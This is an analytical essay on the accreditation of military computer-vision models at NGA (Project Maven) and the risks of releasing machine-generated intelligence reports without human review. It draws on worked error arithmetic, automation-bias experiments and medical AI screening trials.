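In 2026 the agency opened the process to more companies. SpaceNews described a computer-vision accreditation campaign in which firms could have their algorithms validated in 90 days, and SpaceWatch.Global reported that the campaign would run until 21 July. NGA does not appear to have announced which models passed. Accreditation may help a company win contracts, because agencies will regard its model as ready for operational use. This gives companies a reason to take part, but also to optimise for the test. Images taken in the 90 days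 before 21 July would show very little snow in the northern hemisphere, so the evaluators would have to take winter scenes from the archive.

### What accreditation leaves open

Suppose a report states that six launchers were at a base at four in the morning. An accredited detector makes the report more credible, but the accreditation applies to the model's performance across many images. It doesn't establish that this image was clear enough, that it resembled the test images, or that the operator used the threshold from the test.

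The detector is only one part of the system. Other software has to count the boxes, match them to the right base and write the sentence. If that software counts the same launcher twice where two photographs overlap, the report can be wrong even if the detector is right about every box. DefenseScoop reported that the pilot would cover generative AI as well as traditional computer vision, but Whitworth emphasised visual models, and the 2026 campaign concerned computer vision. Accrediting the complete chain from image to finished report would be the more relevant test for a product that nobody reads before release, but it isn't clear that anyone has done this.

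Models also change. In the keynote that announced the first accreditations, Whitworth described GAMBLER, a system that lets troops create a new image-processing model in the field in hours or days. A 90-day accreditation process is too slow to approve each of those models before use. NGA could accredit the method of building and testing them, which fits its original definition of accreditation, but that would provide less assurance about any one model. Even for models that are updated more slowly, the agency needs a rule on how much a model can change before it loses its accreditation, and it hasn't published one.

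### The public record on accuracy

Public figures on Maven's accuracy are few and mostly old. The earliest come from US special operations forces in Somalia, where the project deployed algorithms on drone video at the end of 2017. Kraus, relaying Manson's findings, writes that the operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it. With help from a contractor, they later got some value from it, and during one raid an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Yet more than half of the software's detections were still wrong. An analyst watching video could ignore the false detections and still benefit from the correct ones, but unreviewed reports with the same error rate would have been worthless.

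In 2023 Mark Munsell, NGA's director of data and digital innovation, said of the agency's computer vision, "We're not good enough" (USGIF, *NGA’s Mark Munsell Envisions Accuracy with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He said that some combatant commanders expected perfect identification and locations accurate to within two metres, so that they could aim a guided weapon. He gave no figures for how far short the models fell.

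In February 2024, Bloomberg reported the best-known comparison of Maven with people, using figures from the 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. These figures are out of date, because computer vision has improved a great deal since then and NGA has retrained its models. A single percentage also doesn't separate missed tanks from false alarms. The drop in snow still shows how far an overall figure can mislead someone working in bad weather.

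More recent official statements are more positive but less detailed. NGA says Maven has improved its models' accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but doesn't say which people it compared with the models, what objects they were looking for, or what the weather was. Whitworth said in 2025 that the agency's tests of multimodal models were showing gains in speed and in the completeness of identification, but the agency has not released the models' error rates. He also told The Cipher Brief that the best way to judge the year was by how quickly the models ran. Speed is a reasonable measure if an analyst will check the output, but without that check NGA would have to put precision and recall first.

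### When conditions change

A model can pass its test and then do badly in use because the images it receives differ from those in the test. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 tanks, 950 in clear weather and 50 in snow. A detector that finds 90 percent of the tanks in clear weather and 30 percent of those in snow would score 87 percent. On a northern front in January, where four out of five tanks are in snow, the same detector would find only 42 percent, and its accreditation would still be valid.

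Unfamiliar terrain can have the same effect. Developers sometimes hide the problem by cutting large satellite images into small tiles and dividing the tiles at random between training and testing. Neighbouring tiles show the same soil, light and buildings, so the test is easier than real use. Keeping whole regions out of the training data gives a more accurate estimate of how the model will perform somewhere new. Evaluators can also hold out whole seasons or individual satellites.

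A change of sensor may matter even more. Optical cameras record reflected light, so cloud or darkness can hide the scene from them. Radar works through both, but a tank in a radar image appears as a pattern of bright reflections, nothing like a photograph. Evaluators therefore learn almost nothing about a radar model from an optical test. NGA is interested in multimodal models, which can take in both kinds of image, partly because combining sensors should help when one fails. Combining them also gives evaluators more to test, because the system has to work when the radar image is an hour older than the photograph and the tank has moved in between.

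Decoys are harder to test for because an adversary designs them after studying what the detector responds to. An inflatable launcher with the right outline may earn a high confidence score from a model that has learned to recognize launchers by their outlines. Infrared or radar may expose it, unless the adversary has added a heater and metal reflectors. SpaceWatch.Global reported that Damien Tyrrell of the drone company Shield AI, speaking about satellite navigation at the 2026 GEOINT Symposium, said that false data a system accepts is worse than no data. A detector that returns nothing under thick cloud may prompt someone to look again, whereas a convincing decoy produces a normal-looking report. Tests therefore need images of decoys that the developers have never seen, and someone has to keep adding new ones.

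The Georgetown report describes the clearest public example of people handling a model that got worse in use. Operators in the 18th Airborne Corps switched algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had fallen, which they could do because they were viewing the output alongside the imagery. Readers of an unreviewed report may have no image, and without one they can't tell a wrong count from a right one. To replace that safeguard, NGA would need analysts to examine a random sample of reports after release, with enough from each season, region and sensor to reveal a failure limited to one of them. It would also need to decide beforehand at what error rate to stop the product, and give someone the authority to stop it.

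## Calculating the errors that reach the reader

Once NGA has chosen a product and a detector, it can estimate how many false reports readers will get and how many real objects will go unreported. To do this, it needs the detector's recall, its false-alarm rate (the share of empty locations where it reports an object) and the base rate. NGA does not appear to have published all three for any product, so the figures in the worked example below are illustrative.

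### A worked example

Precision follows from the three numbers:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all locations that produce a true report, and the denominator is that share plus the share that produce a false report.

Suppose a satellite photographs 10,000 patches of ground and 200 of them hold a launcher, a base rate of 2 percent. A detector with a recall of 90 percent finds 180 of the launchers and misses 20. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it also reports launchers on 98 of the 9,800 empty patches. Of its 278 reports, 180 are true, so its precision is 65 percent. More than a third of the reports are false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 1 percent.

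If a strict analyst checks all 278 reports before release, keeping 95 percent of the true ones and rejecting 80 percent of the false ones, readers get 171 true reports and about 20 false ones. The analyst wrongly rejects nine reports of real launchers, which, with the 20 the detector missed, leaves 29 launchers unreported. A lax analyst who also keeps 95 percent of the true reports but rejects only 40 percent of the false ones lets about 59 false reports through.

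Removing the strict checker therefore adds 78 false reports and restores nine true ones. If missing a launcher does more than about nine times as much harm as reporting one that isn't there, readers are better off without the check, even before counting the time saved. For the lax checker, the threshold is a little over four times. Whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on how good the checkers are, which only experiments can establish.

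The value of a check also depends on how rare the object is. If only 20 of the 10,000 patches hold a launcher, the same detector finds 18 of them and reports about 100 that don't exist, so precision falls to 15 percent. A strict checker removes 80 of the false reports and loses about one real launcher, which makes the check much more useful than before. To reach 90 percent precision without a checker, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of 0.02 percent, or one false report per 5,000 empty patches.

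Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem with real satellite images in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*. They trained a detector on 101 Chinese missile sites and tested it on images, one in five of which showed a site. It found 99 percent of the sites and raised a false alarm on about 0.25 percent of the other images. They then used it to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China, an area with 16 known sites that they had kept out of the training data. The detector found all 16 but wrongly flagged 338 other places, so 4.5 percent of the places it flagged were missile sites.

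Analysts were meant to review the results. In an earlier search of the same area, people took an average of 42 minutes to review about 2,100 candidate sites. At that pace, they could check these 354 in about seven minutes. Sending them out unreviewed would save that time but give readers 338 false reports.

NGA could accredit a model at the lower levels without having measured its recall or false-alarm rate, if it has kept the order Whitworth described to the Council on Foreign Relations in 2024. He said a model would move up through the agency's levels one at a time. The first would cover documentation and people's training, the second the training data, and only the third would compare the model's outputs with its inputs.

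The base rate has to come from the places the satellite will photograph, and it changes whenever NGA uses the detector somewhere new. Whitworth's figure of 0.00002 percent describes how much of an image an object fills, so it can't be used as the base rate.

### What a higher threshold buys

NGA could try raising the detector's threshold instead of using a checker. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and recall from 90 percent to 70 percent. The table compares the result with the other options.

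| | True reports | False reports | Launchers missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **200 launchers** | | | | |
| No check | 180 | 98 | 20 | 65% |
| Strict checker | 171 | 20 | 29 | 90% |
| Lax checker | 171 | 59 | 29 | 74% |
| Higher threshold, no check | 140 | 10 | 60 | 93% |
| **20 launchers** | | | | |
| No check | 18 | 100 | 2 | 15% |
| Strict checker | 17 | 20 | 3 | 46% |
| Lax checker | 17 | 60 | 3 | 22% |
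| Higher threshold, no check | 14 | 10 | 6 | 58% |

With these figures, the higher threshold gives better precision than even the strict checker, but it misses about twice as many launchers, which makes it a poor choice for warning of an attack. A reader who knows only that precision is 93 percent can't tell that the reports leave out nearly a third of the launchers, so NGA needs to state recall as well.

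More evidence can sometimes improve this trade-off. Cannaday and colleagues added detectors for the parts of a missile site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and combined their results around each candidate site. One combination cut the false sites from 338 to 39 and still found all 16 real ones. Another cut them to 11 but missed one of the real sites.

These results probably overstate accuracy somewhat, because the researchers tried more than 200 combinations and reported the ones that did best in this area. The test of recall was also small, with only 16 sites, and a method that misses 17 percent of sites would still find all 16 about one time in twenty. Even the combination with 39 false sites had a precision of only 29 percent, which is far too low for reports that nobody checks.

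### When many reports are wrong together

The arithmetic so far gives the expected number of errors, but not how they cluster. Detector errors often have a common cause, such as weather, a faulty sensor or a gap in the training data. They then all skew the reports in the same direction, instead of partly cancelling out across a large number of reports as independent errors would.

If 100 bases held ten launchers each, a detector with 90 percent recall would count about 900 launchers, ignoring false alarms. With independent errors, the total would be between 881 and 919 on 19 days out of 20. If snow then covered 40 of the bases and recall there dropped to 60 percent, the total would fall to about 780 although no launcher had moved. A reader who saw launchers disappear from dozens of bases in the same week might well conclude that an army was deploying, and the launchers would seem to return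 when the snow melted.

The forty reports of missing launchers all come from one fault, so they are not forty independent pieces of evidence. If the errors in any two reports have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error over n reports is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent. With 100 reports and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 10.9, so the 100 reports provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. In *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, a guide to making maps from satellite data, Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026) warn that map-makers who treat neighbouring errors as independent severely underestimate the uncertainty of their totals.

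Improving a detector can also create a false trend. In 2020, Ceccherini and colleagues used a satellite-based map of forest loss to report that the area of forest harvested had risen abruptly after 2015, by 54 percent in Finland and 36 percent in Sweden. Two years later, in *Harvested area did not increase abruptly*, Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues compared the map with more than 120,000 field observations from the two countries' forest surveys. They found that the map had become much better at detecting harvests after 2015, and that this explained most of the apparent rise.

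Before that comparison, Ceccherini and colleagues had answered earlier critics by checking more than 5,000 points by eye, and still found a 35 percent increase for the two countries combined. Breidenbach and colleagues objected that this check dated the tree loss using images from Landsat, the satellites that had also supplied the map's data. Landsat had become more sensitive over time, so the check repeated part of the map's error. An analyst who reviews a launcher report using the same snowy photograph as the detector may likewise repeat the detector's error.

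Something similar could happen with military counts. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says that Maven's algorithms weren't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in 2022. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight, and the software began to find things. A daily tank count during that period could have jumped the morning after a retraining, even if no tanks had arrived.

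NGA can guard against misleading comparisons between two periods by recording the model version with every count and running any new model over the older images first. It can also exclude bases under snow or thick cloud. These steps don't help with a fault that nobody has noticed, so a person should check any sudden change across many sites, even when each report looks normal.

### Why a correct count can hide errors

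False detections can offset missed ones in a total count. With 200 real launchers and the strict checker, the software would miss 29 launchers and report 171 true ones and about 20 false ones, for a total of 191. That total is within 5 percent of the correct number, despite about 49 individual errors. It may be good enough for a reader following the size of a force, but for someone who needs to know where the launchers are, about one in ten of the reported locations is wrong and 29 are missing.

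Without a checker, the count would be 278, which is 39 percent too high. With only 20 real launchers, it would be 118, nearly six times the true number. The number of false alarms depends mostly on how much empty ground the detector searches, so a search over a large area can produce a high count even when there are few launchers.

If NGA knows the error rates, it can correct the total:

estimated number = (reported number − false-alarm rate × locations) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

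For the 278 reports, this gives (278 − 100) ÷ 0.89 = 200. But the correction works only while the error rates stay the same. If snow cuts recall to 60 percent, the detector will report 218 launchers, and the formula, still using the clear-weather rates, will give 133. This apparently precise figure would wrongly indicate to readers that a third of the force had gone.

Correcting the total doesn't correct the list of locations either. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) maps a rare kind of land cover. The researchers compared the map with hand-labelled samples, derived a correction factor of 1.26 for the total area, and used it for the countries where tree crops were scarcest. They noted that the adjustment left the individual pixels unchanged, so adding up the map's pixels gives a different total. An unreviewed report with a corrected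 count and an uncorrected map would have the same mismatch.

People can also estimate a total from a small sample of images. *IS-COUNT* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the number of buildings, cars, brick kilns and swimming pools in various regions this way, in some cases using as little as 0.01 percent of the images a full search would need. *DISCount* (2023) uses a detector to choose which images people should examine, then combines their counts into an estimate with a confidence interval. It was designed for collections too large to review in full, such as satellite images of damaged buildings. Such a method could give NGA a human-checked weekly total for a whole country while people review only a small fraction of the images, but it wouldn't help someone asking about one particular base on a given night.

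### Errors that generated text can add

Even if every detection is correct, a sentence describing one may be wrong, especially if a language model writes it instead of software that fills in a template.

Some models write directly from an image. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows typical mistakes they make when answering questions about overhead images. One model described a swing-like structure that wasn't there, and another missed vehicles entering a car park. Others gave the wrong colour for a basketball court or the wrong position for a vehicle. In a military report, a wrong position could put a launcher outside a base when it is inside.

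A language model that works from structured data has fewer chances to make errors. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine openly available models turned short lists of facts into one or a few sentences, in four languages. Another language model graded the results, after the researchers had compared its grades with their own. The two largest models added unsupported information in 0.6 to 0.7 percent of their outputs, and the smallest ones in 3.6 to 12.8 percent. Models also left out facts, named the wrong thing or reversed a relationship. An intelligence report that reversed a relationship might confuse the unit that moved with the unit that replaced it.

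If the rates were similar at NGA, a large model writing one sentence about each of the 180 correct detections in the worked example would add something unsupported to about one sentence, and a small model to between 6 and 23. But the test covered Czech and Slovak general knowledge, and the small models did very poorly in one of its languages, Upper Sorbian, which has few speakers. The rates for English military reports could be quite different, so NGA would have to measure its own.

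A model may also replace new data with what it learned in training. The researchers deliberately changed some facts in the data, and one model, given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, wrote the true date, 1620. In an intelligence report, the same error would place a regiment at its old base after it had moved, despite new data on its location. This seems to be uncommon, since altered facts lowered the average faithfulness score by only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative made almost no difference.

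Longer summaries leave more room for unsupported claims. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on summaries of clinical trials for different audiences. The 51 annotated summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, on a scale from one to three where three means fully faithful. This was the worst of six scores. The sample was small and stronger models are now available, but an intelligence summary is closer to explaining a record to a particular audience than to restating a few facts, so the result is a reason to test the agency's actual reports.

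Some misleading sentences contain no false fact. The error categories in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) include phrases such as "used to be", which can imply a change that the data doesn't show. A report that a base "used to hold" eight launchers suggests that some have left, when cloud may have hidden part of the base. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) points out that a report can also change the statistical meaning of the whole even when each fact is supported. Suppose software monitors 300 airfields and writes about the three with the largest increases in aircraft. Each sentence may be true, but together they suggest a build-up even if the total across all 300 is flat.

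Software can compare every number and place name in a report with the data fields, and NGA could hold back any report where they differ. Misleading emphasis is much harder to catch automatically. Fixed sentences are safer for unreviewed products, and they should state how much of the site was visible.

### Checking a sample instead of every report

NGA can estimate how often its reports are wrong by having analysts check a random sample. If a share p of all reports is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen reports are all correct is (1 − p) to the power n. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so if analysts check n reports and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 1 percent for 300 reports and 0.1 percent for 3,000.

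The sample size needed hardly depends on how many reports NGA sends. If it sent 100,000 a year, checking 3,000 would take 3 percent of the work of checking them all. Sampling also exposes a bad product quickly. At 65 percent precision, a random sample of ten reports would include at least one false report about 99 percent of the time. If analysts find one error in 300 reports instead of none, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

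The calculation assumes that the sample is random, that errors are independent and that the system stays the same. Analysts would learn little about the other reports by sampling only those that readers complained about. Errors in 300 reports from one clear morning may not be independent, because the reports share the same weather. If NGA retrains the model, analysts have to draw a new sample. If only 5 percent of reports come from snowy places, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Even if analysts find no errors in those 15, the upper limit on the error rate in snow is still 18 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent, they have to check 300 reports from snowy places and find no errors.

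The calculation also assumes that the analysts recognise every error they see. If they notice only 40 percent of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 supports an upper limit of 2.5 percent on the error rate instead of 1 percent. Sialelli and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 30 percent or more between people interpreting images for map checks. To avoid confirmation bias, they recommend several interpreters who are independent of the map-makers and don't know what the map shows at each place. NGA could do the same by giving analysts the image without the report and comparing their answers with the report afterwards. Where possible, the analysts should also have a second source, such as radar or a later photograph, because an image that misled the detector could mislead them too.

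Analysts can find false reports by checking the reports, but to find missed launchers they also have to examine places where the software reported nothing. In the worked example, the software reported nothing in 9,722 patches, 20 of which hold a launcher. A random sample of 300 of these patches would contain none of the launchers about 54 percent of the time. Analysts can improve their chances by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as at known bases or in patches that scored just below the threshold. They then have to give those patches less weight in the estimate to correct for the extra sampling. The tree-crop researchers similarly took extra samples around the edges of the areas they had mapped.

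Even a well-designed sample is poor protection against rare, grave errors. Suppose one report in 100,000 wrongly states that a country is preparing to launch missiles. A sample of 3,000 would have a 97 percent chance of containing no such error. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 300,000 reports without such an error, or three years' output at 100,000 a year. Past samples might also contain no examples of a new decoy. The 3/n rule counts every error equally, so a false launch warning counts the same as one extra truck reported in a car park. Sampling therefore can't replace having a person check such reports before release.

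## What a human check catches

The more of the machine's mistakes NGA's analysts would have caught, the more the agency loses by no longer having them confirm each item. The launcher example assumed that a strict checker rejects 80 percent of false detections and a lax one 40 percent. NGA has published no such figure for its analysts, so the evidence has to come from other people doing similar work.

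### Expert analysts and machine boxes

The closest experiment is old and small. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) asked 12 expert image analysts from the Israeli Air Force to find military targets in radar images. Each image held 10 to 18 objects, a mix of targets and distractors, and the analysts clicked on every object they took for a target. In half the test blocks, red boxes surrounded some objects, as if a detector had picked them out. The researchers set the precision of the boxes at 80, 50 or 33 percent and told the analysts which it was. For comparison, the analysts also searched mirror images of the same scenes without boxes.

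| Precision of the boxes | Targets marked, without boxes | Targets marked, with boxes | Distractors marked, without boxes | Distractors marked, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 71% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| 33% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 21% |

The analysts marked more targets and more distractors with good boxes, and fewer of both with bad ones. With bad boxes, they missed 14 more of every 100 real targets than they did with no machine. Setter and colleagues concluded that the boxes had changed how willing the analysts were to call something a target, but not how well they could tell targets from distractors. With only 12 analysts, the researchers could easily have missed a modest change in that ability.

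The Israeli analysts rejected false objects about as well as the strict checker in the worked example, but they were much worse at keeping true ones. Even with the best boxes, they marked 71 percent of real targets, while the strict checker keeps 95 percent of real launchers. At the analysts' rates, a check of the 278 launcher reports would have removed about 71 false reports and about 52 true ones. Readers who consider a missed launcher at least one and a half times as bad as a false report would be better off without that check.

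That calculation is rough. The study counted all the distractors that analysts marked, with or without a box, so it doesn't show how often they accepted a wrong box. Radar images are also harder to read than photographs, and analysts would probably discard fewer real launchers with clear optical images. But the result is a reason not to assume that an expert's rejection is always right.

### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

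Larger experiments have measured automation bias in people with less skill. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each of ten partly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

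Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. This includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them, so they probably switched more often when it contradicted them. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew the least about AI switched in 20 percent of rounds, those with a moderate background in 25 percent, and those with the most in 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

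The experiment's implications for analysts are less clear. The average participant identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Participants who identified all five correctly changed their answers after AI advice less often (18 percent of the time) than those who identified none (more than 25 percent).

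*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. In the easier rounds, the cadets abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated the rates at 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

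An error can get past a person who has independently made the same mistake. The researchers didn't count those cases as automation bias, so their results don't show that cadets stop 92 percent of a machine's errors. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 23 percent of the AI's wrong recommendations would have matched a wrong answer they had already given. With the 8 percent in which they gave way, about 31 percent of the errors would have survived. The same sum for the civilians gives 66 percent. The cadets would therefore have caught roughly two-thirds of the AI's mistakes and the civilians one-third, close to the strict and lax checkers in the worked example. The real figures may be worse, because the practice rounds had no time limit and no obscured features.

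Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and took this as evidence of algorithm aversion, an undue distrust of machines. The figure is probably weak evidence of distrust, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. Someone who was right from the start and stayed right therefore seems to count as having rejected the advice. The AI was right in about half of the trials, so a figure of 45 percent of all trials would mean that people rejected nearly nine-tenths of its correct advice. Cadets who could identify most of the aircraft unaided would not have refused correct advice that often.

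Participants in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw the advice. An analyst confirming detections sees the machine's box and label first and may never form an independent view, so the experiment may understate how often analysts defer to the machine. NGA could address this by having analysts say what an object is before the software reveals its label. That takes longer, and NGA may only have time to do it for the most important reports.

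The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for aids the researchers described as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as for those described as still in testing (4.6 percent). The two groups of aids were equally accurate in the experiment, so the cadets were deferring to the description. Kahn and colleagues regard this as sound calibration, which it would be in ordinary life. An analyst who knows that NGA has accredited a detector may likewise check its output less carefully, even in snow or fog, where its test results no longer apply.

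### Better models, less careful checkers

When a model is accurate, the analysts checking it see few errors, and people tend to miss rare things even when they are searching for them. If one detection in 200 is false, an analyst may accept hundreds in a row before seeing an error. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of automation research that found people missed significantly more errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, who study image review for nuclear inspections, similarly found that users of high-performing models sometimes miss subtle but important errors, and that users' expertise affects how they respond to a model's mistakes.

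The share of errors that a check catches may therefore fall as the model improves, though the number that reach readers can still go down. If a detector's false reports drop from 100 to 10 while the checker's catch rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, readers get 6 false reports instead of 20. But the check removes only 4 false reports instead of 80, and it takes about the same amount of analysts' time if the total number of reports hasn't changed.

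Laboratory experiments can't easily supply the catch rate for a modern detector and a trained analyst. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* ran five experiments using a common test in which people look for T shapes among L shapes with the help of a mock model. In another Sandia project, *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, machine help affected a general search task and a nuclear-inspection task differently. A figure from one kind of image is therefore a poor guide to another, and NGA would have to measure its own catch rate.

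### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The best-known description of US military personnel confirming machine outputs one by one is in Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. An officer described to her how he quickly agreed with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), which interviewed Manson, he was an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later accepted it. He could see little information about why the machine had flagged each potential target.

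The story shows that at least one trained officer confirmed detections very quickly and thought this worth mentioning. A record that a person accepted an item is therefore weak evidence that the person examined it. The story doesn't show how many of the items were wrong. If the images were clear and the model was nearly always right, a careful officer would also have accepted one item after another. To tell whether he was really checking, we would need to know how often he rejected something, how long he spent on each item and what happened when the machine made a mistake. Nobody has published those figures, and one officer's habits are not much evidence of how common the practice is.

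The pace makes hurried checks more likely. Manson told GZERO Media that the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and about 5,000 afterwards. The higher rate is about one target every 17 seconds.

Even an unhurried check may address the wrong question. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack in Syria in October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

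If Barakat's account is true, the detection was still correct, because there was a vehicle on the road, and an analyst asked to confirm it would have accepted it. The error was in the conclusion about who was inside, which checking detection boxes would not have corrected. A person reviewing a finished report can at least ask whether the image supports its conclusion, so NGA would lose more by dropping the review of interpretations than by dropping the confirmation of boxes.

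### Where medicine removed a reader

Some doctors have gone further than these experiments by giving software part of a reader's job and then tracking their patients' outcomes.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and determines whether a patient should see an eye specialist, with no clinician interpreting the images. Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (2018) on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care clinics, comparing its results with those of a specialist reading centre. It detected 87.2 percent of the patients who had more than mild eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the others, exceeding the minimums of 85 and 82.5 percent that the researchers had set before the trial.

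The system therefore gave a clean result to about one in eight patients who had the disease. Doctors can tolerate this because the damage usually develops over years and the patient is due for another screening in 12 months. Many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination. The case for having machines count aircraft at airfields that no analyst has time to look at is similar.

ChestLink, a software product, reports only the chest X-rays it judges to be normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. It received European certification for this in 2022. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), a retrospective study by Plesner and colleagues, tested it on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, with specialists re-reading every image to establish the correct answer. The software identified 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1 percent. The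 hospitals' original reports had identified only 72 percent, though radiologists probably don't mention every minor finding.

This caution limited how much work the software could save. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, about 8 percent of all the images. It also cleared the 10 abnormal X-rays it had missed, so about one in 13 of those that would have been reported as normal was actually abnormal. In a later study of 1,961 patients, using a different product, Plesner and colleagues set the software to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports had. At that setting, its misses were more serious on average than the radiologists', possibly because the radiologists knew why the patient had come in. Equal error rates therefore don't guarantee equal harm, and NGA should compare how serious analysts' and models' mistakes are, as well as how many they make.

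The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. In much of Europe two radiologists read each mammogram, so a clinic can drop one and still have a person look at every image. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm. One radiologist and the AI led to the detection of 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. The AI as the only initial reader would have led to 246. But whenever any reader flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it before deciding whether to call the woman back, so even the AI-only figure depends on a human check of every suspected cancer.

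A second Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. Cancers that appeared between screenings, the usual sign that a screening missed something, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was too small to show that AI was better, but AI-supported screening met the trial's standard for being no worse. It detected 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent with standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women without cancer.

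The mammogram trials are good evidence that a second reader can be redundant. But NGA removes the only reader when it sends out a report that no analyst has seen, and the trials only weakly support doing that.

### Why the medical results transfer only partly

All of these programmes mainly remove human review from negative results. A radiologist still checks scans that the software flags for possible cancer, and a specialist still examines patients it flags for possible eye disease. With machine-generated intelligence reports, positive results often go unreviewed, because a commander receives a report that something is there and nobody checks it unless the commander asks. A closer parallel to the medical programmes would be software that sets aside airfield images in which nothing has changed and passes the rest to analysts. The medical evidence supports that arrangement better than it supports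 unreviewed reports of a launcher.

Doctors also usually find out the right answer. A biopsy settles whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and a tumour that screening missed is usually found within a few years, so Swedish researchers could count the misses. But if a detector misses a launcher under netting and the launcher moves the next night, nobody may ever know. For some subjects, NGA can find out whether a report was right. If software reports that a ship is heading for a port, the agency can check whether it arrives, and a clear photograph on Tuesday can settle how many bombers were parked under Monday's haze. These products are the best candidates for going without review, because the agency can learn from its mistakes.

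Past tests are also a less reliable guide for military imagery than for medical scans. A medical trial that ended last year is a fair guide to next year's patients, because tumours don't adapt to the software. An adversary can tailor decoys to the detector, so the detector's past accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy now, and its errors will fall where the adversary wants them. An analyst looking at the same photograph may be fooled too, but can question why a unit that always hides its launchers has parked six of them in the open.

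The last difference is who sees the errors. The Food and Drug Administration examined the eye-screening trial before it authorised the system, and manufacturers must tell it about malfunctions that could seriously hurt a patient. Researchers published the failures along with the successes, so outsiders can know that one in eight patients with eye disease got a clean result. NGA assesses its own models and publishes none of their error rates. Its inspector general and Congress can ask for classified figures, but a commander reading an unreviewed report has nothing like a published trial to consult.

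### Is a hurried check worth having?

Critics of military AI argue that human confirmation can become a formality. Toh and Ayoub (2026) point out in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that commanders and operators are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently, but may become too willing to defer to the algorithm. In an episode recorded with Jon Bateman in March 2026, Manson said it isn't enough to be told that a human will always decide, because the public also needs to know whether that person had enough time and would doubt the machine or themselves first.

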